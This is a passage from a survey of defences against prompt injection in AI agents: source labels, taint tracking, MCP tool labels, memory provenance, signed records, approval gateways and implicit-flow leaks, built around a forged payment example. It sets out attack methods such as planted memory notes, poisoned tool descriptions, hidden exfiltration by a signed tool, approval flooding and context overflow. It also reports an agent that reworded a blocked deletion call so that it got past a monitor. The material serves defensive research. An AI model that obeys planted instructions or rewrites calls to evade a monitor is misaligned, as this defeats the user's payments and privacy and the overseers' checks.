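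| Tested version of PACE | 0 | 67.2 | 0 | 33.3 |

The path check stopped attacks largely by preventing the agent from doing its work. In AgentDyn, it proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 calls, and the agent completed tasks because the effect check overruled the resulting blocks. The certified version doesn't allow the effect check to overrule them, so it would probably complete about as few tasks as the path check alone. Most of PACE's measured security came from comparing actions with the user's request, and only a little came from tracing the source of their data.

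In the main experiment, Li and colleagues compared PACE with other defences on eight benchmarks and three models. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. On the full benchmarks, its task completion rate was at most about three percentage points below an undefended agent's, a much smaller loss than in the AgentDyn sample above.

A count of wins can hide high attack success rates. With GPT-5.6-luna, 8.1 per cent of attacks in the worst AgentDojo group still succeeded, as did 30.8 per cent in the stronger version of InjecAgent. Some of the comparisons may also be unreliable. Li and colleagues ran the rival systems themselves, and in the WASP web tests, attacks on their FIDES agent succeeded more often than attacks on an agent with no defence. Their version of CaMeL let through 36.1 per cent of attacks in the worst AgentDojo group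 on GPT-5.6-luna, while Fan and colleagues recorded no successful attacks with CaMeL on older models. Wang and colleagues found that the unrefereed work in their survey is concentrated in areas such as runtime enforcement, and they advise more caution about conclusions there.

An adaptive attack failed in all 30 cases against the tested version, but succeeded in 21 of 30 without a defence. The upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the attack's success rate against the tested version is still 11.4 per cent. The test used one model, and each search was limited to 50 runs. Every attack also aimed at something outside the user's authority, so the result doesn't cover cases where the user asks the agent to pay an invoice and the invoice is forged.

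### How the program learns an argument's source

In an ordinary agent, the model writes each argument as text. A payment request contains an account number, but nothing in the request shows whether the model copied it from the address book or from a stranger's email. The program has a record of everything the model has read, but not of which part it used. Influence estimates are statistical attempts to identify that part. The alternatives are to have the model refer to a stored value instead of writing it, or to compare what it wrote with text from known sources.

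FIDES and CaMeL store values in variables and pass them by reference, so each value keeps its tag and the program can tell where an argument came from. PACE's guarantee also covers values that the surrounding program holds and passes on in this way, but it covers text the model composed itself only if the program can connect that text to a recorded value.

References can work even if the planner reads the email. The stranger might persuade it to pass the variable that holds his account number, but that variable is tagged "email", so the program will block the payment. He could instead persuade it to pass the electrician's account, which is in the same address book. A rule that accepts any address-book entry would allow this, so the rule also has to require that the entry is the plumber's.

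However, the model can't change a value it only refers to. If the invoice lists 200 euros for labour and 40 for tax but gives no total, the agent needs a tool that adds the two and merges their tags. References help even less with a letter or a summary, where the user wants the model to write something new.

Matching lets the model write arguments normally. The program can demand a match with a trusted source, or it can forbid a match with an untrusted or secret one. The two rules fail in opposite ways when the model rewrites a value:

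| Method | Model copies the value exactly | Model rewrites or translates the value | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass by reference | Not needed | Impossible without a tool | Extra tools and steps |
| Require a match with a trusted source | Program allows it | Program blocks it | Blocks legitimate new values |
| Block a match with a forbidden source | Program blocks it | Program allows it | Blocks legitimate reuse and allows disguised copies |

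Requiring a match in a trusted source works well for account numbers, because a legitimate number rarely needs rewriting. It doesn't matter where the model got the number. If the stranger's email quotes the plumber's real account number, copying it from there sends the money to the same place. PACT takes a similar approach to arguments that need protection, assigning low trust if it can't identify the source. For less sensitive arguments it uses a language model, whose answer may be wrong.

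Short values can also match by coincidence. If the user mentions flight 240 while asking for the payment, a simple comparison could wrongly attribute the invoice's amount of 240 euros to the user.

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows the weakness of blocking data that matches a forbidden source. It describes a monitor that stores fingerprints of 12-character fragments from files, web pages and tool results as the agent reads them. When a call would move data across a protected boundary, ordinary code looks for those fragments in the data and applies the developer's rules about which sources' data may go to which destinations. The monitor separately checks that the call has permission. Approvals have to come from the developer's settings or from the software that runs the agent, so a sentence in a document claiming that the user has approved a refund doesn't count.

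In one test, an agent was cleaning up a mailbox, and a planted memory file falsely claimed that the user had approved permanent deletion. AGATE blocked a call because its text matched a registered source. The agent then rewrote the parameters, and its next request reached the deletion tool, which was simulated, so no mail was lost. Rewording a request doesn't normally get it past exact code, but it can when the code compares wording, as AGATE's check did here.

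Under the same rule, AGATE also refused at least one call in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Zhang and colleagues attribute five of the eight refusals to legitimate reuse of text and two to file names that matched by accident. The eighth correctly applied the configured rule. They don't report how many tasks failed as a result of the refusals. They removed four other false alarms by no longer scanning the agent's descriptions of its commands, which often repeated text the agent had just read.

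Software can decode some encoded text before comparing it. AGATE's design can decode common formats such as base64, although the tests did not include this feature. PACE checks for protected values in a fixed list of encodings. Neither approach catches a paraphrase or a translation, and PACE can also miss a secret that the agent sends in pieces. If an argument matches nothing in PACE's records, PACE gives it a new node with no link to earlier data, so the path check finds no path to cut. The effect check may still block the call if the user didn't authorise it.

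This is a more serious problem for secrets than for account numbers. A program can list the accounts the user trusts, but it can't list every sentence that doesn't reveal what's in her diary. If the agent reads the diary in English and writes to the plumber in French, a text comparison may find no connection. To guarantee that the diary doesn't leak, the program has to label the whole message as secret, even if it says only that the user is free on Tuesday.

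## Who assigns the source label and whether it survives

Every check on the plumber's payment relies on a label that the program attached when the data arrived. If the program labels the stranger's email as the user's own note, an enforcing system will propagate the wrong label and approve the payment. Narisetty and colleagues count assigning provenance as part of the trusted base of all these defences, and found it under-specified in every system they surveyed.

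### Channel, author and authority

A source label can record the channel through which data reached the agent, the author who wrote it, or the author's authority. A channel might be a mail server or the box where the user types. Authority is the author's right to decide a particular part of an action.

The program can identify the channel because it fetched the data itself, but it has to infer the author from evidence such as a login or a signature. It can't get authority from the data, because authority comes from the user or from an organisation's policy. The plumber may state his price and choose the account he is paid into, but he may not decide whether the user pays him or where she sends the electrician's money. If it were certain that the plumber had written the email about a new account, the program could reasonably use that account. The address-book rule is strict because an email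 is weak evidence of who wrote it.

Suppose that email passes DMARC, a check that the domain in the sender's address authorised the message. A stranger who has stolen the plumber's password can send mail through the plumber's own server, so his message passes too. It is then correctly labelled as coming from the plumber's domain, even though the plumber didn't send it. At a shared provider such as Gmail, where anyone can open an account, a pass is even weaker evidence of who sent the message. DMARC is useful for rejecting forgeries, but an agent that let any authenticated email change the plumber's payment details would pay the stranger. Ringing the plumber on a number the user already had would be safer, since the stranger would need to control the phone as well.

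A web page arrives through one channel but can have many authors. A developer who trusts a town council's website also trusts the comments that strangers leave on it, unless the program labels the two separately. Kolluri and colleagues used this kind of separate labeling in their WASP tests. It requires someone to know which parts of each site outsiders can write to.

Pasted text comes through the system's most trusted channel, but a stranger may have written it. Narisetty and colleagues note, following Willison, that if someone tricks the user into pasting untrusted content, the labels are wrong from the start. A chat program could mark pasted passages as untrusted, since it can usually tell pasting from typing. But if the user pastes an account number and types "pay the plumber here", she has chosen the account, and a strict rule would block the payment she asked for. The program could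 show her the number and treat her confirmation as an endorsement. If she pastes a whole email and asks whether it looks genuine, nothing in the email should authorise a payment.

### Tool descriptions and skills

A tool's description is also text, often written by an outside supplier. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) notes that the description guides which tool the model calls and with what arguments. The model reads every description before it chooses a tool, so a malicious description can influence payments even if the agent never calls the tool it describes.

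Correctly labelling even one such description as untrusted would make every reply in Costa and colleagues' agent loop untrusted from the first step, because replies inherit the labels of the tool descriptions. The program would then block every payment. Hiding the description in a variable wouldn't help, because the model needs to read it to use the tool. The developer has to approve the text or leave the tool out.

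A skill is a reusable set of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. Treating it purely as data would make it useless, because the agent is meant to follow it. A user who installs a skill endorses only that version, so an update needs a new endorsement. *SMCP*, a proposed security layer for MCP, uses signed tool definitions to detect tampering. This can catch a description altered after the developer approved it, but not one that was already malicious then.

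*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) points out that the host (the application that runs the agent) reads a server's own list of tools, but MCP does not specify which servers the host may use. The paper proposes an attestation step before the host admits a server.

*PrISM* (Anderson, 2026) instead uses a language model to screen descriptions, alongside a proxy that tracks taint through MCP. GPT-5.4-mini, the model Anderson found most cost-effective, had an AUC of 0.985, meaning it would rank a random poisoned description as more suspicious than a random harmless one 98.5 per cent of the time. That is a good detector, but any poisoned description it misses enters the planner's context as trusted text. On the InjecAgent benchmark, the taint-tracking proxy cut the worst-case success rate of injections in tool results from 67.75 to 0.13 per cent, but the agent could do somewhat less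 without a human.

### Data that arrives without a label

A developer will eventually forget to label something. Narisetty and colleagues report that in the deployed form of FIDES, a missing label defaults to trusted. The agent then works normally, and nobody is likely to notice the missing label until an attacker exploits it. If missing labels defaulted to untrusted, the program would block a legitimate action, and the developer would find out when a user complained.

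An untrusted default is therefore safer only if the developer responds to a blocked task by adding the missing label. If too many tasks are blocked, she may switch off the check instead.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has cautious defaults for the hints that servers can attach to their tools. Unless a server states otherwise, a client should assume that a tool can make destructive changes and deals with outside parties. According to a March 2026 post by the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026), many servers supply no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

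### Source labels in MCP

Of the existing hints, `openWorldHint` is the closest to a source label. It marks a tool that deals with people or systems outside a closed domain. The hint applies to the tool as a whole, so every result of a mailbox search gets the same mark, whether it is the user's own draft or a stranger's email.

SEP-1913, a Model Context Protocol proposal from engineers at GitHub and OpenAI, would put labels on the results themselves. According to a summary in the discussion of *SEP-1862*, a server could mark returned data as sensitive, private or open-world, attribute it to a source, and label each item in a mixed result separately. Clients and servers would carry the labels through the session. The project still listed SEP-1913 as a draft in mid-July 2026.

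Under this proposal, the server would still assign the labels, and a malicious server could assign false ones, such as declaring that a tool only reads files when it actually deletes them. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it can't trust.

One option is for the host to accept a server's claim that its data is untrusted, but ignore a claim that the data is trusted unless the host has its own reason to trust the server. Accepting the "untrusted" label may block a few legitimate tasks. The maintainers likewise advise developers to rely on deterministic controls for actual guarantees.

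*Agent libOS* (2026) has the runtime, the software that runs the agent, assign source labels. The runtime labels MCP responses, and the model can't declare in a tool argument that a destination is trusted. The runtime also keeps a label when the model appears not to have used the data, unlike the influence estimators, which drop it.

### How a summary loses its source

Suppose that on Monday the user asks for a summary of her mail. The agent reads an email from a stranger and saves a note from it in long-term memory: "The plumber's account is now 4471." In July she asks the agent to pay the plumber. It retrieves the note, which looks like something it learned from her. The note contains no command for a filter to catch, and the email is no longer in the context.

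Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, call this memory provenance laundering. Their remedy, PPMF, records each memory's source, trust level and change history in fields that the model can't write to. From lowest to highest, the trust levels are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. "Trusted tool" means the tool is authentic; if it reads an outsider's email, its output still counts as external.

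The non-amplification rule limits the authority of every claim q in a memory m:

auth(q, m) ≤ min { auth(oᵢ) : oᵢ ∈ supp(q) },

where supp(q) is the set of observations that support the claim. A claim can have no more authority than its least trusted support. In the example, the claim about account 4471 remains external however often the model rewrites it. Only a confirmation that the platform has recorded can raise its level, and that confirmation must match the user, the target, the type of risk and the scope. A note containing the words "the user has confirmed this" doesn't count.

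Before a call runs, ordinary code compares the call's risk with the authority of the relevant memories. External memories are enough for reading data, but purchases, messages and password changes need a user-confirmed memory. The plumber's new account fails this test. The user's confirmation of another account doesn't help, because the code looks for memories that match this call's arguments.

Finding supp(q) is the hard part. PPMF follows explicit pointers where they exist, and otherwise matches arguments such as addresses and account numbers with the stored fields. If several memories match, it uses the least trusted. But a model that summarises ten emails together may leave no clear record of which email supports which sentence. The safe choice would then be to give the whole summary the lowest trust level of anything the model had read, which brings back over-tainting.

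Xu and colleagues tested the design with memories written by Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral models from 2023 and 2024. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-14B on two sets of 30 attacks and 12 legitimate actions:

| Defence | Standard set: attacks succeeded | Standard set: legitimate actions completed | Adaptive set: attacks succeeded | Adaptive set: legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
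| None | 93.3 | 100 | 93.3 | 100 |
| Content filter | 20.0 | 50 | 93.3 | 100 |
| Gate without memory provenance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPMF | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

PPMF's perfect scores follow almost directly from the experiment's set-up. The gate allows risky actions only with a recorded confirmation, and every legitimate action came with one while no attack did. The experiment does not measure how often PPMF would interrupt a user who hadn't confirmed anything yet.

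With undefended summaries, between 95.8 and 100 per cent of malicious cases in scenarios based on AgentDojo produced a memory that presented outside content as the user's history or as an established procedure. With Qwen2.5-3B, the rate was 99.0 per cent, but only 8.3 per cent of the attacks succeeded, so a test that counted only completed attacks would have missed most of the mislabelled memories. When the writing model was asked to mention sources in the memory's text but there was no gate, attacks on two models in the standard set still succeeded 96.7 and 100 per cent of the time.

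When 20 per cent of the provenance labels were missing, PPMF let no unauthorised action through, but the completion rate for confirmed actions fell to 81.4 per cent. When 10 per cent of the confirmations were forged, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded. The attack rate is close to the forgery rate because PPMF has no second check to catch a false confirmation.

*SafeFlow* (2026), a defence for groups of agents, similarly allows a model's explanation to serve as evidence about a label but not to remove a taint.

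### Signed records along a chain

A model's payment request may pass through several programs. One retrieves memories, another applies the policy, and an adapter converts the request into the bank's format. If the adapter drops the source of the account number, the bank software can't determine whether the earlier policy check covered the number it receives.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, attach signed records to the request and check them before it takes effect:

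1. A trusted service records the source of each field, together with a hash of its value. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the value changes.
2. An untrusted value needs a signed release before it can fill a protected field. The release names the exact value, field, task and tool, and sets a limit and an expiry time.
3. Each program signs a receipt containing hashes of what it received and what it passed on. A verifier works out which fields changed and rejects any change without an approved justification. It also rejects any step that lowers the data's taint or widens the request's authority.
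4. The final program accepts only a single-use permit for that exact action, and checks immediately beforehand that nobody has revoked the user's grant.

A release could let the 240 euros on the plumber's invoice fill the amount field, with a limit of 300 euros. If a faulty adapter changed the amount to 2,400, the verifier would detect that the field had changed without justification. If the invoice itself were for 2,400, the value would exceed the limit.

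Some changes are legitimate, such as when the adapter has to replace "the plumber" in the user's request with an account number. CONTINUITY then requires a signed statement from a trusted directory that the name belongs to that account. The adapter can't make this statement itself, so someone who takes over the adapter can't redirect the money by substituting a different account number.

Zheng and Yang wrote 32 types of fault, placed each in four settings such as payments and email, and generated 20 variants of each pair. CONTINUITY allowed no harmful effect in these 2,560 attack tests. It completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous tasks for a decision. The strongest incomplete combination of checks, which had a policy gateway and a final permit but didn't verify the step between them, allowed harm in 65.6 per cent of the attack tests. Producing and checking the records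 took a median of about 7 milliseconds.

These tests check whether the code does what its designers specified. They don't include a language model, since they assume that the attacker already controls it. The 20 variants share a template, so only 128 cases are distinct. Two founders of the security company ZAST.AI designed both the faults and the checks. CONTINUITY also depends on the agent's software to record everything the model reads. If that software leaves out an email, the signed record will be authentic but incomplete.

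### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key issued a value and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove that the key holder had the authority to set the value, that the value is true, or that using it is harmless. For example, an adapter can put the stranger's account into a payment and sign the result correctly. CONTINUITY therefore checks the signer's role and the reason for each change as well as the signature. These checks would still not detect a false invoice signed by the plumber himself.

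Signed software has the same limit. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a correctly signed MCP tool that uses an outside service to extract text from documents. Hidden code in the tool saves a salary sheet from one call and adds it to the tool's next legitimate request to the service. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which restricts where a tool can send data, blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address when its kernel-level controls were on. It did not stop the hidden transfer in any trial, under any of the seven configurations. This is outside MCPGuard's guarantees, since the destination was on the permitted list.

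The attack also shows how a tool's memory can make a label wrong. CaMeL and FIDES label a result mainly from the tool's identity and the inputs of the current call, but a local MCP server usually runs for the whole session and can remember earlier inputs. Aun and colleagues report a reply that CaMeL labelled public although the tool had carried over data from an earlier call. Costa and colleagues' labelling formula covers this case only if the developer counts the tool's memory among the stored items the tool may read.

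Aun and colleagues run each call in fresh copies of the tool, made from a process that has never held user data. Each copy gets only the data that its destination is allowed to receive, so hidden code has no forbidden data to send. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, whereas data leaked in 5.9 to 74.5 per cent of runs under the other defences they tested.

### When the rule drops out of the context

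Rules can disappear as well as labels. Suppose the user begins a long session by telling the agent never to pay an account outside her address book. As emails and tool results accumulate, the conversation may no longer fit in the space available, and the agent's software shortens it before the next call to the model. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, describes three ways in which the rule can fail:

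- The software drops the message that contains the rule.
- A summary weakens the rule, for example to "be careful with new accounts".
- The rule survives but becomes attached to the wrong thing, such as the electrician's payments.

An attacker could encourage this just by sending a lot of text, with no planted instruction for a detector to find. It can also happen without an attacker.

Santos-Grueiro replayed records of real agent runs from two frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, while reducing the space available. A rule in the protected system text survived every reduction, but a rule in an ordinary early message was often lost or weakened. One AutoGen setting dropped it once the other material would fill three quarters of the space for data, and an OpenHands setting that summarises old messages weakened it when space was tighter.

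The fullest of the original runs used about 11 per cent of the space for data, far below these limits, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents lose rules in practice. In a separate test, five models that had lost a rule made no forbidden requests in 90 runs. But 90 runs are too few to rule out a rate of about 3 per cent, and the requests in the test gave the models no particular reason to break a rule.

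The simplest precaution is to check before each call that every active rule fits, and to stop if any doesn't. In 48 tests that deliberately supplied more rules than would fit, software that only repeated the active rules continued with an incomplete set in 25. With the check, it stopped in those 25 cases. An agent that stopped in half of its ordinary tasks would not be much use, but these tests don't measure how often that would happen.

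A more reliable arrangement keeps the authoritative copy of the rule outside the context, where a reference monitor checks each payment against it. The copy in the prompt only helps the model plan. If that copy disappears, the model may request a payment to the stranger, but the monitor will still block it.

Labels need the same protection when the software shortens a conversation. Suppose it replaces the stranger's email with a summary and then recalculates the conversation's label from the remaining messages. If the summary doesn't inherit the email's label, the conversation will be labeled trusted again even though it still contains the stranger's account number.

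## Approvals, indirect influence and harmful answers

The program can't complete the plumber's payment by itself, even with correct labels and a check on every call, because the amount has to come from the untrusted invoice. The usual solution is to ask the user. Her approval endorses the 240 euros only if she saw what she was approving and the program then makes exactly that payment.

### What makes an approval an endorsement

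*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval. An attacker who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that runs. The second condition comes from European payment rules, which tie a payer's authentication code to the amount and payee shown to the payer. If either changes, the code becomes invalid.

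An agent that asks "Shall I pay the plumber?" in its own chat window meets neither condition. The answer "yes" doesn't specify an account or an amount, so a hijacked agent could ask the same question and then pay a stranger. The agent can also write to the channel that carries the answer.

Kodathala and colleagues built a system called ASU, which would handle the payment as follows:

1. The agent sends the proposed call to a gateway on a separate machine.
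2. The gateway writes the call in a standard form Δ, with every argument and recipient, and computes a hash h of it.
3. The user's phone displays a card that the gateway generates from Δ. The agent's own explanation appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
4. If the user approves, her phone signs a message containing h and a number that is valid only once.
5. The gateway verifies the signature and runs the stored Δ, once.

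If the agent resubmits the call with 2,400 euros instead of 240, the hash no longer matches and the gateway refuses.

Many approval mechanisms lack this link between approval and action. *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) describes two ways a person can approve one operation and get another. The display can leave out part of the operation, or someone can change the stored request after approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent frameworks. They were able to test eight approval mechanisms for changes to the arguments after approval, and four allowed such changes.

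One experiment tested how much the display affects approval decisions. A hijacked agent tried to email a report to the user's boss with a hidden copy to an outsider. Fifteen language models acted as approvers, and all of them approved the email when they saw only the agent's description. All fifteen refused when they saw the gateway's card. The experiment had no human participants, so it shows that the card contained the necessary information but not that a busy person would notice it.

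To endorse untrusted data, the user needs to know which values are untrusted as well as exactly what the action is. ASU's card warns about first-time recipients and lists the account number, but it doesn't show where the agent found that number. In the plumber's case, a better prompt would show that the account comes from the user's address book and the amount from an email. In the stranger's case, it would show that the account comes from an unknown sender and differs from the one the user saved.

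The program has to take these sources from its own records, because the agent's account of them may be wrong. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes three coding agents that asked for approval before running any command. Planted data misled the models about which steps had taken place, so the reasoning they displayed made a malicious code change look safe.

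### How carefully people check

Approval fatigue means that people who see many prompts stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which contains the largest test so far, reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced the prompt for one command in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

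Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with its auto-mode classifier, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The company was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on projects they cared about. The classifier is still a detector, so the change replaces a poor detector with a better one.

People do better when they have more information and expect trouble. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

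| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from linking them could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

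The volunteers knew that their job was to review requests, and they made only 12 decisions. At their pace with the best display, a developer who gets a hundred prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them. Few people would keep that up, and many already avoid the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made the command's effect clear.

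An attacker can also send many requests and wait for a mistake. Suppose an unusually careful user catches 98 per cent of bad requests, independently each time. If she receives 20 such requests, the chance that she approves at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. Kodathala and colleagues found five frameworks in which a single model turn could create 20 pending approvals. ASU limits such floods, but the floods still succeeded in 45 to 60 per cent of trials with a simulated human approver.

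### Whether exceptions undo the enforcement

If every invoice needs an approval, the user decides every payment, and how well the rule protects her depends on how carefully she reads the prompts. Narisetty and colleagues point out that asking for endorsement lets an attacker target the user's judgement. On this view, a system with frequent exceptions takes a lot of effort and still relies on someone detecting attacks, and that person is a user tired from approving requests.

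A narrow exception limits the damage from a careless approval, though it doesn't make one less likely. If the user's approval covers only the amount, the account must still come from the address book. If she then approves a forged invoice for 2,400 euros without reading it, she overpays the plumber, but the stranger gets nothing. If her approval covers the whole payment, the same mistake could send the money to the stranger. A record of what she approved also makes it easier to find the mistake and ask for the money back.

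Approvals need a limit on the total as well as on each one. With a cap of 300 euros per payment, ten careless approvals can lead to a loss of 3,000 euros. One attack by Kodathala and colleagues splits a large payment into pieces that are each too small to need approval, and ASU counters it by adding up payments over a period.

The argument for narrow exceptions is convincing for payments, where a program can fix the recipient and cap the loss. It is weaker for a letter that quotes the user's diary, since no one can undo the disclosure or measure its size. It also fails if the exception stays in force after the case it was meant for. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options silently widen what the system trusts. Anthropic found that 43 per cent of active users of its command-line tool had rules allowing any program in a language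 such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.

Even a carefully designed consent process can have this problem. In FlowSeal, Shim and colleagues' defence for private records, a request for consent names the records, the recipient, the purpose and the channel. But under the formal definition, consent moves the recipient to a trusted list, and the system always permits sending data to anyone on that list. Taken literally, this definition would let a recipient approved for one record receive all of them. An implementation should store the consent with the named records.

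The number of exceptions affects security as well as convenience. If people become less careful with each prompt, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done, an unnecessary prompt about a newsletter makes the user more likely to miss the one about the stranger.

### Information in choices, errors and delays

An agent can reveal information without copying it. Suppose the user asks her agent to arrange the plumber's next visit, and the agent reads her diary and offers him Tuesday or Thursday. The message contains nothing from the diary, but the plumber can guess that she is busy on the other days. This is an implicit flow, because the agent's choice of days conveys the information.

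Errors and delays can reveal information in the same way. A step might fail only if a private file contains a certain word, or take longer if the file is large. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their system, one through indirect dependence on private data and one through errors that an attacker can trigger. The developers also discuss a timing leak, which their implementation reduces.

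An agent can also reveal private information by leaving something unchanged. If it corrects every false entry in a shared list of personal facts, anyone who can see the list learns that the remaining entries are true. Shim and colleagues built an attack on this that leaked between 54 and 76 per cent of the private items under five defences that relied on a language model's judgement. With FlowSeal, the rate fell to 2.3 per cent. FlowSeal's check against the protected records can catch a revealing edit even if the edit contains no private text.

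### When a refusal gives something away

A reference monitor itself creates an implicit flow whenever it refuses a call. Suppose a hijacked agent tries to open a protected record and the monitor blocks it. If the error message differs from the one for a missing record, it reveals that the record exists, and the agent can pass this on in a later message that looks harmless. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) names this pattern in its title. Ordinary taint tracking misses the leak because the blocked call returns no data to label.

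Chinaei's monitor, ARM, keeps a graph of the agent's calls and the data they return, and adds refused calls to it:

1. When ARM refuses a call, it records the refusal as a node in the graph.
2. It draws a "counterfactual" edge from that node to the agent's next call, meaning that the call might have been different without the refusal.
3. Before any call runs, ARM searches the graph backwards. If a path to the call includes a counterfactual edge, it blocks the call.

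ARM assumes that the refusal influenced the next call, without testing whether it did. This makes the check simple and fast but crude. In the plumber example, after the program refuses to pay the stranger, the agent should look up the plumber's account in the address book, but ARM would block that lookup because it follows a refusal. FORGE, by contrast, tells the agent why it blocked a call.

The printed algorithm seems even stricter than Chinaei intended. When ARM blocks the second call, that call also becomes a refused action, so the third call gets an edge and ARM blocks it too. As printed, the algorithm would let one refusal stop the agent for the rest of the session. Chinaei also says ARM can miss a leak that passes through several later calls, so the working version presumably lets some calls through.

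Chinaei wrote three attacks to test ARM, only one of which used a refusal. ARM blocked all three, while a simpler monitor that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the run missed them all. This shows that the graph can represent the leak, but the tests did not measure how often ARM blocks legitimate work, and Chinaei doesn't claim that it catches every implicit flow.

A developer can prevent some of these leaks more easily by giving the same refusal whether or not a record exists. If the decision depends only on the request and a public rule, an attacker could have predicted it and learns nothing from it. This approach won't work when the check has to read the secret. FlowSeal's check returns only "safe" or "blocked", without a reason, but each result can still reveal up to one bit about the private records. Limiting the number of refusals helps reduce this leak. Claude Code's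 auto mode, for example, returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### Why a monitor can't block every implicit flow

The program could block every implicit flow from the diary only by making the agent treat outsiders the same way whatever the diary contained. The agent would then offer the plumber the same times whether or not the user was free, which would defeat the purpose of reading the diary. Enforcing integrity has the same problem, as the span veto showed with the invoice.

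Shim and colleagues tested a version of FlowSeal that blocked any message to a recipient the agent didn't know if the message might depend on private records. The share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 72.4 per cent to zero, partly because the simulated owners of the data ignored every request for permission. To avoid such losses, Costa and colleagues settled for explicit secrecy, which does not cover implicit flows.

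Developers can still restrict the flows that matter most by giving the quarantined model a typed answer to fill in, limiting the number of attempts, or adding a fixed delay. The plumber will learn something about the user's week, but he doesn't need to know why she is busy on Wednesday.

### Harm through permitted actions

An attacker may not need a forbidden action. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the totals to her auditor. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice lines into a report, which it then sends to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a monitor that checks only those would allow the email.

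Labels on the data don't easily solve this. If the invoice lines carry a label that forbids sending them to the auditor, the totals inherit it, because the agent calculated them from those lines. Hossain and colleagues' monitor also gives each output the ancestry of all its inputs, so the forbidden report and the permitted totals can have the same ancestors. To tell them apart, the monitor needs information about what each step did to the data. A trusted tool that only adds up columns could release its result, but nothing guarantees that a file written by the model contains only totals.

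The monitor also uses the recorded steps, and it detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. When the program blocked the flagged calls, the rate of unsafe effects with one agent fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent.

An agent can also do harm without breaking any instruction. Suppose the user asks it to read reviews and buy a good boiler for under 2,000 euros. *Agent Data Injection Attacks* notes that attackers can fabricate price comparisons and product reviews to sell overpriced goods. The shop is permitted and the price is within the limit, so the purchase is allowed. A label can record that a stranger wrote a review, but it can't show whether the review is honest. A rule that kept reviews from influencing the purchase would block the task, because the user asked the agent to rely on them.

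### Answers that mislead the user

A misleading answer can do harm even if the agent takes no consequential action. Suppose the user asks, "Has the plumber changed his account?" The agent reads the stranger's email, says yes and gives the new account number. A reference monitor on tool calls has nothing to block. Narisetty and colleagues expect the problem to grow as people act on more of what agents write, and note that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such attacks.

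The answer can also defeat the payment rule later. The stranger couldn't change the user's address book through the agent, but if she believes the answer and types in the new number herself, the program labels the entry as trusted. The next time she asks the agent to pay the plumber, the stranger's account passes every check.

Labelling the answer would partly help. RTBAS already computes a label for the agent's reply, as Zhong and colleagues describe. A program could show this to the user as a note that the answer relies on an email from an unknown sender, which would give her a reason to ring the plumber before changing his entry. The label also stays with the reply in the conversation, so if she says "pay him at that account", the number is still marked as coming from outside.

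For a few important facts, the program could also show the trusted value. When the user asks about the plumber's account, it could display the address-book entry next to the claim from the email and label each with its source. The stranger could still make the claim, but he couldn't make it appear to come from her address book.

For ordinary summaries, a single warning label on the whole answer would be much less useful. Almost any summary of incoming mail uses messages from outsiders, so the label would appear every day and the user would probably stop reading it. Labels on individual sentences would be more informative, but the program could only estimate which email each sentence came from.

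Labels can't mark what an answer leaves out. If the stranger's email causes the model to omit the plumber's message cancelling the job, the summary contains no false sentence to label. The program could list every email the model read beside the summary, since it has an exact record of them. The user might then notice the plumber's name and open his message, but only if she checks the list, which is the kind of work the summary was supposed to save her.

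## How enforcing systems hold up under attack and in use

Researchers have tested enforcing systems mostly on fixed lists of attacks, usually AgentDojo's. Developers once tested detectors and specially trained models the same way, and adaptive attackers then broke most of those defences. Narisetty and colleagues think confidence in enforcement is premature because a fixed list measures resistance only to attacks written before the defence existed.

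### What an adaptive test has to include

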